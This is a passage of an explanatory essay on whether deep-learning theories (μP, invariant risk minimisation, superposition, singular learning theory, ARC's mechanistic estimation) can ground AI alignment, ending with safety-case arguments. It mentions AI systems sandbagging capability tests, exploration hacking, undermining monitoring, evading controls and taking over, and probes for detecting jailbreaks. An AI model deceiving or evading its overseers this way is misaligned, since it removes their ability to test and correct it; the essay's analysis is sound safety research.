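Later work has found problems in some of those cases. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that a learning rate chosen on a small image model worked on wider models of similar depth but not on a much deeper one, which is consistent with a theory that covers only width. Researchers still disagree about transfer across depth, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026). *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains that longer training is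 another major challenge because developers usually train larger models for more steps.

Even for width, the theory has a gap. The small network must be wide enough for the best learning rate to have settled, but its performance must still improve with width, or nobody would need the large network. Yang and colleagues could not explain why such a width should exist and called this a puzzle. Hayou later proved, in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), that the best rate converges in linear networks, which are much simpler than those developers use.

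To justify transfer, the best setting must converge quickly enough as networks get wider. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) shows that the performance lost by copying a setting is proportional to the square of the error in that setting. If the error halves whenever the width doubles, the loss from copying falls to a quarter. Copying is then worthwhile as long as the benefit of extra width shrinks more slowly than that. But in one artificial task, the best learning rate for networks up to 8,192 units wide was clearly wrong for wider ones, and a researcher could not have foreseen this by drawing a curve through the results for the smaller networks.

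*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) independently tested μP on language models with up to 10 billion weights. The best learning rate usually transferred, but it did not with some common design choices, including trainable scaling factors inside the network and the standard form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) then checked whether the theory's assumptions hold during training. One assumption is that each update stays closely aligned with the inputs, so the changes reinforce one another. This is true if the network learns from one example at a time. With a large batch, an update for one input also contains interference from all the others. In a simplified model, the interference outweighs the input's own contribution by a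 factor of √(B/C), where B is the batch size and C the width. The experiments used batches of about a million tokens and widths of at most 6,144, so the factor is at least 13.

In the experiments, μP's assumptions held only briefly at the start of training. After that, μP made the updates in wide networks too small. Copying the learning rate still worked with independent weight decay, which gradually cancelled μP's correction. With standard weight decay, which preserves the correction, the learning rate transferred poorly in longer runs. A developer who chose weight decay to fit the theory would therefore have done worse.

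Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) give a different explanation in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They identified four differences between μP and the usual set-up and trained models with all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which converts each token into numbers. This may be compatible with the finding about weight decay, since Kosson and colleagues did not lower the embedding layer's rate in wider models.

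But Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found no significant gain from giving the embedding layer its own learning rate. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They fitted a curve to the best rates for models of up to 3 billion weights. According to the curve, the best rate falls by about 40 per cent when the model is ten times larger and by about 55 per cent when it is trained on ten times as much data. On models with 4 and 12 billion weights, the curve's rates gave better results than those from an extended version of μP.

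Transfer can also succeed where the theory gives no reason to expect it. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that include a kind of layer the theory's proofs do not cover. Under the original μP rules, the same learning rate was still best at every width tested, on a grid whose values were roughly three times apart. Rules that theorists had derived specifically for these layers did worse. The standard diagnostic for a correct μP set-up failed in every case, including those in which the rate transferred.

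The theory led researchers to a method that saves a lot of money, but it has a poor record of explaining why the method works. That is acceptable for learning rates, because a developer soon notices a bad one and loses only computing time. With a powerful system, a developer would need to know which parts of the set-up they could safely change.

### Coloured digits

Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses a problem closer to alignment. A classifier may learn a feature that predicts the label only by coincidence, such as the grass in photographs of cows. Such coincidences tend to vary from place to place, and Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using that variation to find a classifier that does well in both settings, which the spam-filter bound assumes exists.

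They divide the training data into "environments", such as photographs from different countries, and look for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. In practice, training adds a penalty whenever a small adjustment to the classifier would improve it in any one environment.

Their main demonstration used images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but they made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment.

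A classifier that relies on colour should be 80 per cent confident in the first environment and 90 per cent in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. One that relies on shape should be 75 per cent confident everywhere, so it avoids the penalty.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
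| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

This striking result came with a principle that explained it and a proof for linear classifiers under certain conditions. But in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Elan Rosenfeld and two colleagues showed that, in their linear model, the principle is guaranteed to work only if there are more training environments than misleading features. With ten of each, a classifier that uses some of the misleading features can satisfy the principle and have a lower training error than the right classifier. The coloured digits had one misleading feature and two environments, so they were an easy case by this count.

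Their result for non-linear classifiers, such as neural networks, is worse. They constructed a classifier that relies on the right features wherever there are training data and on misleading ones elsewhere. It scores almost perfectly by the method's own measure, but it fails like an ordinary classifier when the test data differ enough from the training data, which is the situation people wanted the method for.

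Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimisation, compared it with many other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They used seven collections of images and put the same effort into tuning every method. Ordinary training averaged 66.6 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar environments, and invariant risk minimisation averaged 65.4 per cent. On their version of the coloured digits, the advantage of invariant risk minimisation almost disappeared unless they chose its settings using results from the test environment, which would be impossible with a truly new environment.

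The inventors had designed the digits to have the structure their principle requires. Success on the digits showed that the principle can work on data with this structure, but not that photographs of animals or street scenes have it. The same doubt applies to Aligned AI's smiling faces.

### Tests of a solid framework

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a theory before relying on it where nobody can test the technique itself.

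| Question | Model ships | Learning rates | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the theory identify the quantities that matter? | Yes, for waves | Width, but weight decay turned out to matter too | Only in part; others found how many environments it needs |
| Did it predict results before anyone saw them? | Yes, for a full-sized warship | Yes, for much larger networks | On digits, but not on natural images |
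| Does it predict where it will fail? | Friction, but not vapour around propellers | Partly, and with false alarms | Not for neural networks |
| Can people check its assumptions on the target system? | Yes, in sea trials | Yes, and they are often false | No, because they concern unseen environments |

A list of quantities matters because it gives people something to compare between the small system and the large one. Errors in a theory are also most likely to go unnoticed in this list, since no calculation with Froude's ratio could have shown that the ratio left out air pressure. Researchers have to look for missing quantities deliberately, for example by trying to break the technique in ways the theory rules out.

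A correct prediction supports a theory more if it could easily have been wrong. "This technique will help" is a weak prediction, because many techniques help a little. Correctly predicting whether a technique will succeed on each of twelve new datasets is stronger evidence, because coin tosses would get all twelve right only once in 4,096 tries on average. The theorist has to write the predictions down before seeing the results, because people can explain almost any result afterwards.

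Predicted failures are especially useful because they test whether the theory explains why the method works. If a theorist predicts that a method will fail when updates lose their alignment with the inputs, but it keeps working, then something else explains its success. The theory is then no longer a reason to trust the method, although the method may be fine.

Checking assumptions on the target system is the hardest requirement to meet in alignment. A developer can measure the width of a network or the size of its updates without giving it any opportunity to do harm. An assumption such as "the system is not deliberately hiding its abilities" is harder to check, because the system might deliberately affect the measurement. A theory of alignment is therefore more useful if developers can check its assumptions without relying on the system's cooperation.

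Prover-estimator debate does fairly well by these standards. Its theorem identifies a quantity to measure (stability), a payoff to expect, and a kind of argument on which the protocol will fail. It does much worse on the last question, because developers cannot yet reliably detect exploration hacking, in which a debater holds back its best moves.

A theory that passes every test could still be wrong. By 1850, physicists had used Newtonian mechanics to make many risky predictions that proved correct, including the position of the undiscovered planet Neptune. They discovered its error about momentum only once they could experiment with electrons moving at nearly the speed of light. Those electrons were safe to study, but nobody has found an equally safe way to study an AI system able to defeat its overseers.

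The tests also don't define how much evidence is enough. Froude's theory could be off by a few per cent and still save the navy money. For a catastrophic risk, a developer would need stronger evidence on every question. Narrower claims might be easier to support, since a theory that covers one protocol in a sealed datacentre has fewer assumptions to check than one that covers all advanced AI.

### Who judges

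Someone has to decide whether a theory has passed, and Soares doubts that institutions could do this in the current state of the field. He considers it difficult but perhaps possible in a world that has halted AI progress and where several teams have competing theories of how AI systems think. Each team would have shown its understanding by writing small programs by hand that do what networks learn to do, and by finding strange failures in advance instead of by trial and error. Officials could then listen to the scientific consensus and license the most promising theory for a further step.

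He expects instead that one company will point out how rarely its model says anything offensive, another will say that its tests show the model can't yet deceive people, and a third will plan to have AIs watch one another. Officials will have no good theory for comparing these claims. Perhaps none of them is adequate, but officials who can't say exactly what is missing will find it hard to keep refusing applicants with money and status.

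A reader of his essay objected to its premise that AI used to be more of a science. The reader argued that when researchers had no capable systems to study, people judged a theory mostly by the status of whoever proposed it. As a counterexample, the reader cited the Wright brothers, who came to distrust the published figures for wings, built a wind tunnel and tested over two hundred designs. On this view, better experiments help institutions judge theories, because an outsider can repeat a measurement.

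Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a single number that should go up, as in much of the work on making AI more capable. Normal science is the next easiest, and people evaluate it by asking whether an experiment was sound and what it shows. He places much alignment research in this group and is fairly optimistic about it, since humanity has a good record of evaluating normal science. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because often people can only do so by thinking about it, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good.

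Practical theory building needs both empirical and conceptual judgement. Researchers can check empirically whether the best learning rate stayed the same at eight times the width, or whether a predicted failure occurred. But it is largely a conceptual question whether a theory developed on today's models includes everything that will matter in a much more capable one. The four tests turn as much of the decision as possible into normal science, but experts will still have to argue about the rest.

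Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory may trust it because of what they know about the professors who wrote it. Researchers similarly trust one another to try to do good work. They have less reason to trust an AI system in this way, because it may have learnt to produce research that evaluators like. If AI systems write much of the theory, human judges will have to rely more on the work itself, which will also become harder to follow.

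Independent judges would first need to see the theory, including its proofs and assumptions, which they can do for the debate theorem but not for ACE. They would also need enough access to the target system to measure for themselves whether the assumptions hold, and they would have to choose some of the tests. As the history of the coloured digits shows, people who invent a method tend to test it where they understand it best, and a small choice, such as how to select the settings, can decide the result.

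Judges also need to be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published a benchmark on which their own method did no better than ordinary training, but relying on such candour from a company about to release a product would be unwise. Someone other than the developer should choose and pay the judges. Both sides should agree beforehand on which results would stop a deployment, because an official can refuse more easily by pointing to a failed prediction than by citing a general unease.

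All this takes time, even when the theory is public and many people have a financial interest in getting it right. Independent researchers found the main weaknesses of invariant risk minimisation within about a year and a half. More than three years after μP's GPT-3 result, Kosson and colleagues showed that its central assumptions fail during most of training. By then, the developers of several large language models had used versions of μP.

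## Theories of deep learning offered as a basis for alignment

μP lets developers train a large network more cheaply, but it does not help them predict what the network will do in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers have proposed other theories that might help. The best-known ones are about how networks store concepts, which solutions training favours, and how to calculate a network's behaviour from its weights.

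### More features than dimensions

A layer of a neural network represents its input as a list of numbers, one per unit, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Researchers who study how networks work internally often assume that each feature of the input, such as being written in French, corresponds to a direction in this space. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the idea that a network can store more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

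Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their toy model squeezes a list of features, f, into a shorter list of numbers, x, and then tries to recover the original. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), it calculates

x = Wf, and then f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

W is a grid of learnt weights, Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a learnt adjustment. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

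Suppose two features share a single number, x, with weights of 1 and −1 and no adjustment. If only the first feature is active, at a strength of 0.8, then x is 0.8. The model multiplies x by the two weights to get 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns these into 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only the second feature is active, at the same strength, x is −0.8 and the model again recovers both values. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel out and the model recovers neither. When each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. A model that used its single number for the first feature alone would miss the second on one input in 100.

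Sharing therefore works well for features that are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues found that whether a model stores features in superposition changes abruptly at a certain point. The models also arranged the directions in regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions, and activating one of them produces a false signal of about 0.31 in each neighbour. Setting the adjustment to −0.31 removes the false signals but shrinks the true signal from 1 to 0.69.

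Theorists have since calculated how wide a layer must be for its features to be recoverable. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this work, the width must be nearly proportional to the square of the number of features active at once if a single linear map is to recover every combination of them. For some families of tasks, a network also needs more width to compute with features than to store the results. These results are precise, but Elhage and colleagues had warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

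### Looking for the features in a large model

If a language model stores its features in superposition, a single unit will respond to several unrelated things, so studying the units one by one will confuse researchers. To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It re-expresses the activity of one layer using a much larger set of units, called latents, and reconstructs the original activity from them. Training penalises it for reconstruction errors and for using many latents at once. Researchers hope that each latent will come to represent one feature.

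Some researchers saw sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", in which people would list everything a model represents and check the list for danger. Researchers have trained them on large commercial models and found latents for particular people, emotions and programming concepts. But nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare these latents with.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore looked for a practical task on which sparse autoencoders should help. In a 2025 report, they described trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity, then tested them on requests from other sources, with disguises ("jailbreaks") that were absent from the training data. The test also included innocent requests that looked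 harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

Probes that used only a few autoencoder latents transferred worse than an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all of a layer's activity. Theory had suggested the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn coincidences. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on new kinds of request. A probe that used one latent could not even fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

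The autoencoders did help the team notice that some of the training data ended in telltale brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for misleading patterns and bad data. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still considered the autoencoders useful for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses.

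### Whether the theory failed or only the tool

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment was not a fair test of sparse autoencoders. Even a perfect one might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on a few concepts does not necessarily transfer better than one that depends on many. On this view, the prediction failed because it relied on an extra assumption about classifiers. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision had also rested on several other failed applications and on known faults of the autoencoders, and that such a large gap still suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

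Two results suggest that the autoencoder is at fault. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes also did worse on new requests when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of these features, although all of them were present in the data.

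The linear probe's success fits one part of the theory, since the probe found a direction that reliably separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This does not prove that the model has a single feature for harmful intent, because the direction could be a mixture of many features. Smith and colleagues doubt that a language model has a definite set of "true concepts" at all. If they are right, the toy models are misleading in an important way, because Elhage and colleagues specified the features in advance. Aligned AI also specified features in advance when it put words on its smiling faces.

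Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a language model's computations using as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder latents. This also weakens the original reason for using sparse autoencoders. It does not refute superposition, but it suggests that researchers gave up on studying individual neurons too early.

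The evidence therefore counts mainly against the tool, and the theory still stands as an account of how networks can store features. But a developer needs much more than that. The theory does not identify the features of a particular deployed model, and even if it did, it would not show how the model will use them in a new situation. For enumerative safety, researchers would also need to know that their list of features was complete, and a list that might contain 9 per cent of them is far from complete. Marks expected less from the beginning. He treats autoencoders as a sophisticated way of grouping a model's activity, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already.

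### Why training may prefer the wrong solution

Superposition is about what a network contains after training. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, is about which of many possible solutions a learning system will arrive at. The main formula applies to Bayesian learning, an idealised process that begins with a spread of possible weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data. For a group of similar solutions,

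free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Bayesian learning favours the group with the lowest free energy.

A solution has a low λ if the weights can vary a lot without increasing the loss much. For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, whose best value is zero. If the loss is w², w must stay within 0.01 of zero to keep the loss below 0.0001. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to stay within 0.1 of zero. As the limit on the loss shrinks, the range of acceptable weights shrinks in proportion to the limit raised to the power λ, which is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second.

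The log n comes from the same relationship. With n examples, the data can rule out only weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the best. The share of weights that remains is about (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 20, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 30.

| Training examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the accurate solution | Favoured solution |
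|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 248 | 307 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 11,230 | 10,345 | Accurate |

The learner switches from the simple solution to the accurate one at about 9,100 examples. Before that point, it chooses the simple one even though the accurate one fits the data better.

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this to alignment. Developers mostly align models by choosing what to train them on. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so the intended behaviour may be much more complex than a shortcut that gives the right answer in most training examples. Training could then settle on the shortcut even if the data specified the right behaviour perfectly. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot also trades accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

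Tests that resemble the training data may not reveal such a shortcut, as happened with the CoinRun agents. To remedy this, the position paper proposes working out how patterns in the data produce structures inside the network, and how those structures determine behaviour in new situations. Researchers would need to read the structures reliably, which is the aim of interpretability, and to create them by designing the data, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call "patterning".

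### How far the formula reaches

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps and need not end up where Bayesian learning would. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite an experiment in which the two behaved similarly. In it, Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to work out linear relationships from examples in the prompt. The networks first approached a solution that worked for new relationships and had a lower estimated λ, then moved to one that memorised the relationships in the training data and had a higher estimated λ. This is the order we would expect from the formula if longer training acts like more data.

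In that experiment, the simpler solution was the one people would usually want, since it worked in new cases. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm alignment, depending on which solution is simpler. Researchers can apply the formula to a language model only if they can first find the competing solutions and measure their losses and learning coefficients. They could then calculate which solution is preferred, but they would need another way to tell whether it is aligned.

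Reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, is a further difficulty. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so the model helps to produce its own training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that a theory of alignment will have to cover this, and that researchers need to extend their mathematics to do so. They also accept that understanding a model well enough for safety may be intractable. In reply to people who already believe this, they point to the structure that researchers have found in language models using sparse autoencoders, but negative results on those tools have weakened this argument. For now, developers can use the theory to suggest why a deployed model might have learnt a shortcut, but not to show that it hasn't.

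### Steam engines and the need for theory

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues record an opposing view under the heading "Empiricism is Enough". On this view, developers reached today's capabilities mostly by trial and error, so the alignment techniques they found the same way may keep working on future models.

As people ran steam engines at higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that safety then required a deeper understanding of thermodynamics. They see the same pattern in internal combustion engines and nuclear reactors, and expect it again with AI systems that operate far outside their training conditions.

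The history supports their claim that practice can advance beyond what trial and error can make safe. It is less helpful as a plan, because people turned to theory after the accidents, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody will be able to do this after the first critical failure. Engineers also made boilers safer with inspections, safety valves and better metal, so theory was only part of the solution.

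Thermodynamics also had the advantage that engineers could measure pressure and temperature in both small and large boilers, and the same laws applied to both. In singular learning theory, λ is a candidate for such a quantity, and researchers can estimate it for networks of different sizes. They have not shown that any value of λ, or change in it, marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

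### Rejecting algorithms on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a stricter approach to theory than Armstrong's group. Its researchers are not satisfied with an algorithm if they can think of any plausible way it could eventually fail, so they can reject most proposals without building anything. Under this rule, they would reject the panel of mushroom classifiers as a design for powerful systems as soon as someone suggested that five such systems might coordinate their answers.

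ARC acknowledges that the rule may miss methods that work because of some helpful regularity in real networks, but the rule lets researchers consider many ideas quickly. Armstrong's group started with an easy case, while ARC starts with the hardest cases its researchers can imagine and then looks for simple problems that contain the same difficulty.

Much of ARC's current work is about failures that are too rare to appear in tests. Developers usually look for such failures by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Random sampling is also limited, because ruling out rarer failures takes more failure-free trials.

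ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how understanding a system's structure could help. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in a million cubed, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million samples in total.

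The calculation depends on the conditions being independent. If one of them always caused the other two, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A model that deliberately planned to cause harm might link them in this way. ARC's method therefore needs an explanation of the network that includes any such links.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from a system's structure and never assumes that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose someone tries 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average output close to 1. A mechanistic estimator with an initial estimate of zero would revise it only for those 100 inputs, unless it had an explanation of why the network should always output 1. A mechanistic estimate therefore cannot rely on direct transfer, even from one input to another. ARC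 says it has no formal definition of the term.

Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute, if the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation does not have to make sense to people and could be as long as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it.

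### Estimates for random networks

ARC's researchers first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformers. In a talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, one of them reported that methods using the network's internals beat simple sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights to work out the theory, and published the main result in May 2026.

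In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They wanted to calculate a particular network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them. For a single unit, a formula is enough. If the unit's input follows a standard bell curve, and the unit outputs positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

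For a whole network, Wu and colleagues work through the layers in order. They start with the distribution of the inputs and estimate the averages and correlations of the first layer's outputs, then use these to do the same for the second layer, and so on. They also track higher "cumulants", which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. If they track cumulants up to order K, the average squared error falls in proportion to

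1 ÷ nᴷ

where n is the network's width. With K equal to 3, doubling the width cuts the error to an eighth.

In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the new method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. They did even better on rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives little information about an event much rarer than one in 5,695. With similar computation, the new method had a typical error of under 30 per cent for events about 100 times rarer than that.

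The theory also correctly predicted a failure, which is one of the harder tests of a solid framework. Wu and colleagues expected from their analysis that the estimates would stop improving with width without two corrections, and this happened when they left the corrections out.

The method works less well in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although Wu and colleagues expect it to outperform sampling again in wider networks. Their proof also assumes smoother units than those in most of their experiments. They compare the methods by number of arithmetic operations, but their unoptimised program often took longer to run than sampling.

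### The step to trained networks

The largest gap is that developers deploy trained networks, and training adds structure that random weights lack. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction, with the random network as part of the base case. In the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, an algorithm would update an explanation of the network after every step of training.

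Wu and colleagues took a small step in this direction by using their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less accurate as the network moved away from its random starting point.

ARC has also published some very small trained networks in *AlgZoo* as a challenge. The networks its researchers have studied most are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

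| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the smallest network, the researchers calculated from the weights that it should make one mistake in about 13,000 lists, very close to the rate they measured. In the 432-weight network, they worked out that several units track the largest number so far, leaving out one or more recent numbers. They used this idea to build by hand a larger network that reached 99 per cent accuracy. But they could not explain most of the trained network's other units, or turn what they knew into a good estimate of its accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling at estimating this network's accuracy, though some language models have billions of weights.

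A personal account by an ARC researcher lists what else the plan requires. Developers would need to describe the inputs that real users send, which is much harder than describing a bell curve. They would also need a mathematical definition of good behaviour to train towards, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the work. ARC once hoped to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state this hope as a precise conjecture. The researcher also writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding the structure that training adds.

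ARC plans to watch the network throughout training instead of examining only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, no analysis of the finished network would succeed. ARC hopes that an algorithm that records each structure as it forms could avoid this problem. In one version of the plan, finding an explanation of the model would take about as much computing as training it.

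### The odds ARC gives itself

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have almost always found one eventually. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives this a less than 50 per cent chance of being true.

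He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still considers the research worthwhile, because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. If that happens, he expects people to have months or years to find an alternative in very chaotic conditions. He doubts they would learn much from seeing how the old methods failed, so he wants to do the theoretical work in advance.

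Christiano also mentions one of the main arguments against his project, which is that researchers who want to prevent an AI takeover might do more good by improving existing methods now. In the other 70 to 80 per cent of cases, those methods could work in principle, but an AI might still take over because developers had applied them badly. One advantage of ARC's plan is that people can find out whether it is failing. Christiano thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

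### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a different kind of theoretical support, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is correct, a verifier then proves either that the system will meet the specification or that the probability of harm is below some limit.

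Suppose engineers prove that an AI controlling a chemical plant has at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of letting a tank overheat. The proof covers situations that nobody has tested, as long as the world model describes them correctly. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, such as a valve that sticks in cold weather, the real risk could be as high as about 1 per cent. Similarly, if the specification mistakenly covers temperature but not pressure, the proof does not rule out the AI bursting the tank without overheating it.

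Engineers would therefore need separate evidence for the world model and the specification. An advantage of the proposal is that they can gather some of this evidence without the AI's cooperation, for example by comparing the model's predictions with measurements from the plant. The proposal is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot than to a narrow controller, because the world model would have to include how millions of people react to what the chatbot tells them. The specification would also have to define harm to those people mathematically, which is close to the definition of good behaviour that ARC also lacks. No developer has such a proof for a deployed chatbot.

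## What developers rely on when they deploy

Without such proofs, AI companies mostly decide whether to release a model by testing the model itself. This avoids the main step in direct transfer, which is inferring from a weaker system to a stronger one, but the companies still have to infer how the model will behave in use from how it behaved in tests. They also reuse training methods, safeguards and tests from earlier models, and assume these will keep working as models become more capable. The reasons Anthropic and OpenAI gave for releasing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involve both this inference and this assumption.

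### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) classifies the arguments a developer could use to show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. "Unlikely" here means a probability below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1 per cent, over the deployment period.

In an inability argument, the developer shows that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without supervision. A red team, whose members think like attackers, lists ways the system could cause a catastrophe and designs easier tasks that it would have to master first. The developer then trains the system on those tasks. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. The red team has to be about as inventive as future users, who may combine the system with software that the team never considered.

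In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm if unrestricted, but shows that restrictions and monitoring would prevent it. The red team assumes the system is trying as hard as it can to cause a catastrophe, so the developer doesn't need to know its motives.

A trustworthiness argument applies to systems that could do serious harm but reliably behave as intended. It has to address distribution shift and "black swans", inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically but are so rare that extensive testing may miss them.

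The last kind is deference, in which people rely on AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts. The developer first needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability arguments first, then control arguments, then trustworthiness arguments, roughly in that order. Today's experiments can best support the first two, but inability arguments fail once a system has dangerous abilities, and control arguments fail once it can evade the controls. Developers would then need to argue that the system is trustworthy. The two main ways to do this are to show that the system is not faking good behaviour and to show from its internal workings that it believes its actions are harmless. Both will probably require fundamental research advances.

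OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about Astra's cyber capabilities. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. By the release on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra met this threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

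Anthropic has described a hypothetical case in which developers cannot rule out that a model could deliberately fail capability tests or undermine monitoring. A poor score would not then show that the model lacked an ability. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's attempt to write a safety case for a real model, Claude Opus 4, which took six months and information from hundreds of people. Treating capability, alignment and control as separate pillars proved inadequate, partly because the model could already do some frightening things if nobody monitored it.

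### The grounds for two releases

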